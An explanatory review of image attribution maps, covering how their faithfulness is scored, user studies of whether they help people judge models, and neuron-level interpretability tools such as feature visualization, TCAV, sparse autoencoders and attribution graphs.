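A developer who knows how a map will be graded can search for the map with the best grade. Gu, Wang and colleagues do this for image classifiers and for language models that answer questions about images in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026). They divide each image into about 64 regions. The standard search, Greedy, starts from a blank image, tries adding each region in turn and keeps the one with the highest score. It then repeats this with the remaining regions, which takes about 4,000 runs of the model per image.

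The search optimises the score of the regions kept so far, which is also what an insertion curve plots. Gu and colleagues see this as a strength, since the search intervenes on the image while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients do not. The search does directly test which regions, shown alone on this background, bring back the prediction. But a high insertion score then shows mainly that the search worked, and is not independent evidence that the network relies on those regions in the full photograph.

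Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "dog". When each part is shown alone on black, the dog's collar scores 0.95 and its head scores 0.7, but removing the collar from the full photograph leaves the score at 0.9. The search ranks the collar first and gets a better insertion score, although the network doesn't need the collar to recognise the dog. Blanked images make this more likely, because the search tries thousands of them and can find a combination that the network happens to score highly. A gradient method doesn't run these trials, so comparing the two by insertion alone favours the search.

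Singh and colleagues go further and train a small added network to produce the maps, using an approximation of their own metric as the training signal. The network's good results on that metric show that the training worked, but results on other metrics are better evidence that the maps are faithful.

Gu and colleagues' main contribution, TRACE, searches for a good set of regions as a group before Greedy ranks the rest. When two models had wrongly answered questions about whether an object was in a photograph, showing them only the regions TRACE chose corrected 255 of 270 answers from one and 288 of 300 from the other. This is a real effect on the output, but the search optimises for something close to it, since it tries to get the model to give a chosen answer to a masked image.

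The deletion test is a more independent check because the searches in the main experiments did not optimise for it. Adding TRACE to Greedy raised the insertion score of a ResNet-101 from 0.841 to 0.848 on correctly classified images, but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. For a version of the image network CLIP, insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. The results were more favourable for the models that answer questions about images. Both scores improved slightly for both models on one set of questions.

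## Do maps help people judge a model?

A map can score well on a deletion test without helping the person reading it. Researchers measure usefulness by giving people a task and comparing those who see maps with those who don't. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six kinds of map on people and found that faithfulness scores did not predict which maps helped.

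The results are mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, based on a literature search from February 2024. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without maps, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts overlap because a study may report a benefit in one condition and harm in another, and they don't show how large the effects were. Much of the variation comes from the tasks the studies gave people.

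### Predicting the model's output

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. Researchers call this simulatability. In a fair test, participants learn from maps of example inputs but don't see the map of the new input, because it could reveal the output.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background whether a VGG16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results, and half also saw LRP maps of them. Participants with maps answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph per person. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, six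 correctly and four wrongly, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%, though participants did not know this.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across trials with and without maps, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right only 42.9% of the time. The map of a missed animal usually highlights very little, so it doesn't show what the network failed to find.

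The maps also changed which features participants thought the network used. Of the features listed by people with maps, 83.9% were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. Contrast and lighting can also affect a network's output, but they belong to the whole image, so a map can't easily show their effect.

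Colin and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,150 crowd workers. Participants learned from example images with maps, then predicted a two-way classifier's output for new images without maps. In the first of three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In the second, it separated leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. One control group saw maps of what stands out in an image, computed without the classifier. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions over three sessions.

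| Map shown during learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control, computed without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |

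Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points when the classifier relied on the background, but had the lowest average of all on the ImageNet errors. Müller suggests this was because the classifier often confused two similar species of fox, and its maps probably looked almost the same whether it was right or wrong. A map that marks the fox in both cases doesn't help people predict which species the classifier will choose.

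### Predicting the effect of a change

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people could predict a model's output for a given input and also how that output would change if the input changed. The models worked on film reviews and on a table of personal data used to predict income. The study collected more than 2,100 answers from 32 undergraduates, who took 39 tests in total. Half of the questions used inputs that the model had got wrong, so participants could not succeed just by giving the true answer.

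One of the five kinds of explanation, LIME, scores the parts of a single input as gradient and attention maps do, though none of the five was such a map. LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the income data but by only 0.99 on film reviews, which could easily be chance. Explanations that compared an input with a typical example raised accuracy on changed inputs by 9.53 points. The 11.25 and 9.53 point gains were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one, so the evidence for either method is weak. How highly participants rated an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them with changed inputs.

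*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested 173 participants on classifiers that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first guessed the classifier's prediction, then tried to change that prediction by editing the review without altering the opinion it expressed. They could see the classifier's confidence as they typed. For a BERT classifier, people guessed 57.1% of predictions correctly without highlights, 56.4% after training with LIME highlights and 56.6% after training with Integrated Gradients highlights.

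Highlights from Integrated Gradients did help participants edit reviews to change the model's prediction, but only while the highlights were visible. Participants who saw them changed the prediction for 23.6% of reviews, compared with 15.0% for those who had none. In the test phase, without highlights, the figures were 13.6% and 12.4%. Participants evidently learned which words to edit in particular reviews, but little they could apply to others.

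Participants gained more lasting knowledge from a different aid. Arora and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT, used its weights to highlight words, and listed the 20 most influential words for each class. Participants given this aid changed the prediction for 40.6% of reviews in training and 31.6% in the test phase, although they were no better at guessing the prediction beforehand. The list summarised the classifier's behaviour over thousands of reviews, so participants did not have to infer it from separate maps.

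Even a map that contains the answer may not help much. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave two tasks to 43 people with machine-learning experience. In one, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to correctly identify whether an image contained a train or a bus. Some saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, and others saw an artificial "oracle" map, whose highlighting followed simple rules that always indicated the better network. People without maps chose correctly 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those who had the oracle map throughout, which was not a significant improvement.

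Each group had only about six people, so the averages are uncertain and the study could have missed a real benefit. For example, people who saw SmoothGrad maps only while learning averaged 80.0%, and those who also had them during the test averaged 48.9%, but neither average differed significantly from that of the group without maps after correction for multiple comparisons.

In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. When the network found no train or bus in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83.3% mentioned this pattern when describing the network, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. People with maps may have focused on details of single images and missed a simple rule that applied to many of them.

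### Judging which cue the model used

Maps should be better suited to showing which of two visible cues a model relied on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested this with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written at the bottom. They trained one network on photographs whose captions always named the object and another on photographs with random captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If it still recognised the objects, it must have learned to use the picture.

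Fifty crowd workers then looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps from one of the two networks. For each class and type of map, they saw four photographs and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales. They correctly identified the cue the network relied on more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, both networks relied more on the picture, but workers thought the network trained with correct captions relied more on the caption.

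This result doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or the workers misread them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the picture covers 1,000 pixels with attributions of 0.01 each and the caption covers 50 with 0.1 each. The picture contributes 10 in total and the caption only 5, but the caption's pixels are ten times as bright. A reader who goes by brightness will choose the caption, even though the map is correct.

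The type of map can also matter. Müller describes a 2023 experiment in which people had to report whether a classifier relied on an artefact in the data. Grad-CAM maps helped them, but with Integrated Gradients they did no better than chance.

### Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

In practice, an engineer often doesn't know which spurious features to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a spurious feature (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. For instance, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

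To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images that it had assigned to other classes, added the feature, and measured the fraction that the network then assigned to the class linked with that feature. If adding the tag moved 90 of 100 X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. They treated a network as reliant on the feature if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every feature and class.

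They then compared maps from reliant and normal networks, using the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. When an image contained a tag or stripes, someone who already suspected the fault could find it using maps from a reliant network, but the maps were less effective for a blurred background. They could also raise false alarms by marking a feature the network did not rely on, much as maps did in later watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues.

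When the X-rays contained no tag, the maps did not reliably separate networks that relied on the tag from normal ones. An engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut will probably face this problem, since she has no reason to examine tagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to choose inputs that contain the suspected feature and to compute the map for the class linked with it. The husky and wolf task was easier in this respect because every photograph has a background.

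Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious features. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for concepts such as stripes, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. No type of explanation was effective for detecting reliance on spurious features without a warning. With a warning, only the concept scores were effective, and only for visible features.

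Müller interprets this experiment and an earlier one by the same group more favourably. People who saw maps were less inclined to recommend a faulty classifier and more inclined to recommend a sound one, although they didn't reject the faulty one outright. A small drop in approval is useful if other checks follow, but a hospital that relies only on the map could still put the faulty classifier into use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this.

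In interviews covered by Müller's review, professional developers said maps helped them form and test ideas about which features a model relied on. But some stopped looking after finding one apparent fault in a few images, without checking whether it affected the rest of the data or whether the model had other faults.

### Agreeing with the model when it is wrong

Several studies in Müller's review found that maps made people agree with a model more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. This can happen if people accept more of its correct predictions and more of its incorrect ones.

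Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about 100 images and gets 80 right. The table shows, with made-up numbers, how many of the model's answers a person accepts. Since each question has only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Person's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 78 | 70 + 12 = 82% |
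| With maps | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90 | 76 + 6 = 82% |

With the maps, the person agrees with the model more often but is no more accurate, and misses 14 of its errors instead of 8. The maps have done harm if the six extra missed errors matter more than the six extra correct answers.

People tend to infer that a model is right when its map marks a sensible part of the image. A map that covers a bird's head shows which part of the image influenced the prediction, but not whether the predicted species is correct. In one study that included similar dog breeds, maps had no overall effect on people's accuracy, but reduced it on very difficult images that had been altered to mislead the model. In another, maps made people agree more with low-confidence predictions and less with high-confidence ones. Clear, well-placed maps can even be a disadvantage, because people may accept the prediction whether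 or not it is correct.

Maps can mislead medical experts too. Müller describes a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues in which maps improved diagnosis only when the disease was present. In normal images, they led doctors to diagnose disease. A map always marks some areas as more relevant than others, and doctors may take the marked area for a sign of disease.

Other studies with experts mostly found no benefit. In studies up to early 2024, doctors who saw maps were usually no more accurate than doctors who used the same model without them. Maps also did not help specialists classify sonar images of mines. In one medical study, maps alone gave no benefit, but combining them with the model's predictions and confidence scores did, possibly because of the predictions. The evidence on experts is limited because only 8.8% of the 68 studies tested experts in the subject of the images.

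How a map looks may also matter to experts. In a study of bone fractures, more experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps that used red and blue to mark evidence for and against a fracture.

### Which conditions favour a benefit?

Müller finds that maps help most when the task depends on knowing where the model found its evidence. For example, a map can show that a classifier recognises wolves by their background. Maps help less when a classifier confuses two foxes that look alike, because the evidence is in the right place and the user needs to know how the classifier interpreted it. They were also little help with faults caused by wrong training labels or by resetting some of the network's weights. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels.

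Maps mostly helped people judge the model when its prediction was wrong, where a map can show that the model relied on an unsuitable part of the image. For judging the image itself, maps helped only if the prediction was right and the map could direct people to useful details. This limits how much maps can help with diagnosis, because the doctor doesn't know beforehand which predictions are right.

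Maps have been useful for teaching. In two studies, learners who saw maps as feedback while practising a difficult visual distinction were more accurate in a later test. The learners didn't know where to look, and a good classifier's maps showed them. But maps did not help people estimate ages from photographs of faces, probably because people already knew where to look but not how to judge an age from wrinkles.

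Experienced chess players also benefited from one kind of map that marked important positions on the board. Two other kinds led them to choose worse moves because these maps marked too few or too many positions. Across all the studies, however, the method and the quality of the map mattered less than Müller had expected, and much less than the task.

Some reported benefits come from an easy comparison, such as with random guessing. In one experiment, people chose among four labels such as "class 1" and "class 2", which they could tell apart only by their maps. They did better than random guessing, but this doesn't show that maps would help someone who also knew what the labels meant. People who used maps usually did no better than the model working alone, which is a stricter comparison. In the few studies where they did do better, people often improved just as much without maps, or with maps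 that were deliberately distorted or uninformative.

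## How do input maps differ from tools that group or visualize neurons?

An input map shows where in one input a network found evidence for an output, but not what it detected there. *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for images (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), notes that a map doesn't reveal whether the network has learned "bird beak" or just "bright area".

Other tools start from the neurons and show what a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to, often across many inputs. Grad-CAM has some of this information, because each channel has its own activations, but loses it when it adds the channels together. The table compares input maps with five common neuron-based tools.

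| Tool | Question answered | Unit | Inputs examined | Gradients of the network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input map | Where is the evidence for this output? | Pixel, patch or token | One | Usually, but not for raw attention | Heatmap |
| Feature visualization | What makes this neuron fire most strongly? | Neuron, channel or combination | None, since it builds a new one | Yes, at every step | Synthetic image |
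| Network Dissection | Which labelled concept does this channel match? | Channel | Tens of thousands | No | Name and overlap score |
| TCAV | Does more of this concept raise the class score? | Direction in a layer | Many images of one class | Yes | Share of images, from 0 to 1 |
| Neuron groups | Which channels fire together? | Group of channels | One image in the original version | Only to link groups to a class | A few groups, each with its own map |
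| Sparse autoencoder | Which recurring patterns make up the activations? | Learned feature | Very many | No | List of active features |

### Building an input instead of marking one

Feature visualization creates an image that makes a chosen neuron activate strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains how to do this with the same kind of derivative that a gradient map uses. A gradient map leaves the input image unchanged, whereas feature visualization starts from random noise and adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the neuron's activation. It then computes the derivatives for the new image and repeats the step, a procedure called gradient ascent. Most images in the article took 2,560 steps.

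Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) from two pixels with values between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5), its activation is 0.5 and a gradient map would show its gradient, (2, −1). One step of gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 changes the pixels to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation to 1. Further steps lead to (1, 0), where the activation peaks at 2. The neuron therefore responds most strongly to a bright pixel beside a dark one. This result describes the neuron in general and doesn't show its part in any particular prediction.

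With a real network, plain gradient ascent produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron but don't occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues discuss three remedies. One penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also suppresses genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes are strengthened. The third uses a separate model of what real images look like. This produces the most realistic images, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network and which from the added model.

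Researchers could instead search a data set for the photographs that activate the neuron most. These also contain things that merely accompany whatever the neuron detects, which gradient ascent tends to leave out because they don't increase the activation. But a single synthetic image may show only one of several patterns that excite a neuron. One visualization in the article seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly detected fur. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to the fur.

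### Visualizations that mislead

People often struggle to understand these images, according to four studies cited in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023). In one of them, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that real photographs helped people predict a channel's response better than synthetic images did.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a developer can make the visualizations display almost anything. They built a small circuit into Inception-V1, an image network also known as GoogLeNet. The circuit includes a classifier that outputs E = 1 for natural images and E = 0 for the artificial images that arise during gradient ascent. In simplified form, with F the activation of a feather unit, D that of a doughnut unit and k a large constant, the new unit computes

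A = ReLU(D − k·E) + ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

With k = 100, a photograph with F = 5 and D = 2 gives a first term of 0 and a second term of 5, so A behaves like the feather unit. During gradient ascent, E is 0, so the second term is 0 and A equals D. The visualization therefore shows a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualizations of the whole last layer this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

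A second trick needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so an added unit can stay inactive at the levels photographs reach and determine the visualization above them. In a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units of one layer nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

Few developers would do this deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. If a visualization for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They found that the network processed visualizations largely along different paths from natural images. They also proved that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only for an extremely small set of functions, and that someone would already have to know a lot about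 those functions. In their summary of *Don't trust your eyes*, they recommend feature visualization for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

### Matching channels to names

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replace the picture with a word. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. The procedure needs only forward passes through the network:

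1. Run the network on every image and record each channel's activations.
2. For each channel, find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the channel's activation maps to the size of the images and mark the areas above the threshold.
4. Score each concept by the intersection over union of its labels and the marks, across the whole data set. If the best concept scores above 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for it.

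The threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a channel marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The score is 200/3,800 ≈ 0.053, so the channel counts as a lamp detector although 80% of the pixels it marks aren't lamps. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how networks compared.

Crowd workers judged the names given to channels of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Among channels that people could interpret, workers accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden's colours and textures described few of the patterns there. A channel that detects something missing from Broden gets a poor score or a misleading name, even if it behaves consistently.

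Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single channels with concepts. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information and that the next layer can reverse. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%, so the original channels match human concepts much more often than random mixtures do.

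The rotated network still computes the same function, so a plain gradient or Integrated Gradients map of any photograph would not change. Network Dissection depends on how the network arranges its internal calculation, which these maps cannot show.

### Testing a concept across a class

Network Dissection covers only concepts that someone has already labelled. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced, works with any concept that the user can illustrate with examples. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs the network on both and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations from the striped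 pictures.

For each photograph of a zebra, TCAV computes the gradient of the zebra score h with respect to the layer's activations and multiplies it by v:

S = ∇h · v

S is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Suppose a layer has two neurons, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients for four photographs are (2, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 0.5) and (0, 3). The values of S are 2.0, 0.6, −0.2 and 2.4, so the TCAV score is 3/4 = 0.75.

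Even a random set of pictures produces a vector and a score, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random pictures and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a spurious high score for the concept "dotted" in zebras.

In two widely used image networks, TCAV scores showed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also showed that "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although neither network had learned gender as a class. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested did. On the captioned photographs of cabs and cucumbers, where people reading saliency maps did little better than guessing, the TCAV scores closely matched how much each network relied on the picture.

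Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight. An input map could have marked the aneurysms in one photograph, but someone would have had to inspect many maps to notice the pattern.

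TCAV measures sensitivity, so it shares a weakness with gradient maps. If stripes have already raised the zebra score as far as they can, S may be close to zero. The TCAV score also counts only signs, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a trivial amount gets the same score of 1.0 as one that raises them all by a lot. The vector also captures whatever the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by their similarity to "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because of the suits in the CEO pictures.

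### Groups of neurons

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, look for units that nobody has to name in advance. One layer may have tens of thousands of activations for a single image, which is too many to inspect, but many channels fire together at the same positions. The article groups them with non-negative matrix factorization. This method takes a table A of activations, with one row per position and one column per channel, and approximates it as a product:

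A ≈ W·H

Each row of H is a group and lists how much each channel belongs to it. W lists how active each group is at each position. Neither matrix contains negative numbers, so groups can add to one another but can't cancel each other out. Olah and colleagues found that this made the groups more meaningful, though they represent the activations less efficiently.

The next table shows a made-up layer with three channels and four positions, and the two groups that reproduce it exactly.

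| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Group 1 consists of channels 1 and 2 in equal parts, and group 2 is channel 3 alone. Group 1 might respond to a dog's ear and group 2 to grass. The calculation doesn't use a class or a gradient, so the groups are the same whichever class the user is interested in.

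Multiplying activations by gradients gives each group's contribution to a class score. Suppose the gradients of the "dog" score are 0.5, 0.25 and −0.25 for the three channels, at every position. Group 1 then contributes 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 3, and group 2 contributes 2 × (−0.25) + 2 × (−0.25) = −1. Adding up the channels at each position gives the map (3, −0.5, −0.5, 0), of which Grad-CAM keeps only the positive value, 3. The map doesn't show that two channels together produced the 3.

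When groups overlap, more than one grouping can reproduce the activations exactly. If channel 3 also had an activation of 4 at position 1, group 1 could still be channels 1 and 2, or it could be all three channels in equal parts. The two groups would contribute 3 and −2 in the first case, and 2 and −1 in the second.

The user also has to choose how many groups to make and what information the groups should preserve. Factorizing the activations summarizes what the network detected, while factorizing the attributions would summarize what led to the output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computes new groups for every image and advises against reusing them, so each set of groups describes a single input, as a saliency map does.

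In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) apply a related method to the feed-forward neurons of language models, one that allows negative numbers in one of the two matrices it produces. They find that features with related meanings reuse particular combinations of neurons, which suggests that these features form a hierarchy.

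### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows one in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A common explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations. Suppose cats produce the activations (3, 3, 0) in three neurons and cars produce (2, 0, 2). The first neuron fires for both, so neither a name nor a picture describes it well, but the two combinations are easy to tell apart.

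A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such combinations from a large number of recorded activations. For an activation vector a, it computes feature values z and then tries to rebuild a from them:

z = ReLU(W₁·a + b₁) and â = W₂·z + b₂

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σz. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises many features being active at once. The autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. In the example, it could learn one feature with direction (1, 1, 0) and value 3 for the cat, and another with direction (1, 0, 1) and value 2 for the car. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

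The features depend on λ and on how many the user allows. The rebuilt activations always lose some information, possibly including some that the model needs. Because training doesn't use the model's output, a feature can describe something that is present in the activations but hardly affects the prediction. Finding out whether a feature affects the prediction requires computing its attribution or running the model with the feature switched off.

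Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler methods. AxBench (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tests whether a method can detect a concept in a language model's activations and steer the model's output towards it. Sparse autoencoders detected concepts less well than the difference between average activations with and without the concept, and steered the output less well than an instruction in the prompt. These alternatives require someone to know which concept to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest ones nobody has thought of. AxBench therefore weakens the case for using sparse autoencoders to monitor or control known concepts more than the case for using them to explore a model.

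### Maps for one concept at a time

Neuron tools and attribution methods can complement each other, because neuron tools describe what a unit responds to and attribution methods estimate how much it mattered for a prediction. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines them for a photograph of a Labrador. For each important channel, such as one for floppy ears, it shows a visualization, the channel's contribution to the class, and a map of where the channel fired. It calculates attribution as activation times gradient. Olah and colleagues consider attribution between neighbouring layers reliable because the relationship is essentially linear, but they are less sure of it between layers farther apart.

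Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, extends layer-wise relevance propagation by passing relevance back only through chosen channels. This gives a prediction separate maps for different channels. In the grouping example, the user would see one map for the ear channels and another for the grass channel. *CE-FAM* argues that such methods struggle to clarify what each concept represents, because channels aren't labeled.

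*CE-FAM* starts from concept names instead. It adds a branch to an image classifier and trains it to imitate CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The branch can then score the image for any word, such as "yellow", and applying Grad-CAM's weighting to this score gives a map of the yellow parts. To measure how much "yellow" contributes to a class, the method takes the channels most important to that concept, replaces them one after another with an average value, and records how far the class probability falls.

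In one example, a ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. "Yellow" counted strongly against "indigo bunting", and covering the yellow regions corrected the answer. An ordinary map might have marked the same regions without revealing that their colour was the problem.

However, the maps often put a concept in the wrong place. A map counts as a hit if its overlap with the labelled region is more than halfway from a random result to a perfect one. With one map per concept, *CE-FAM* had a hit rate of 14.9% on the Broden images, compared with 10.5% and 4.8% for two methods that match concepts to single channels. With four candidates per method, the single-channel methods did better on colours. The names also depend on CLIP, which tends to overlook fine details, and there is no correct answer to check the contributions against.

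### Attribution graphs

An input map can highlight only what is in the input, but a language model may rely on an intermediate step that isn't in the prompt. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. An input map for the answer "Austin" could highlight "capital" and "Dallas" but not "Texas".

Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace such steps. They train sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce what the model's feed-forward layers compute. For a given prompt, each active feature becomes a point in the graph. Each arrow between two features is labeled with the first feature's contribution to the second, calculated by multiplying the first feature's activation by the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection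 of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", its contribution is 2. Like an attribution method, the graph shows how much each word contributed, but it also shows the contributions of internal features.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for the Dallas question contained features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone that the model used the Texas features to reach its answer. The researchers also found that the model could choose a rhyming word before writing the line of poetry that leads up to it.

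The graphs are also incomplete. They treat the attention weights as fixed, so they don't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. Special points in the graph stand for whatever the learned features don't reproduce, and an important step can be hidden in them. The full graphs are far too large to read, so researchers prune them and group related features by hand. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
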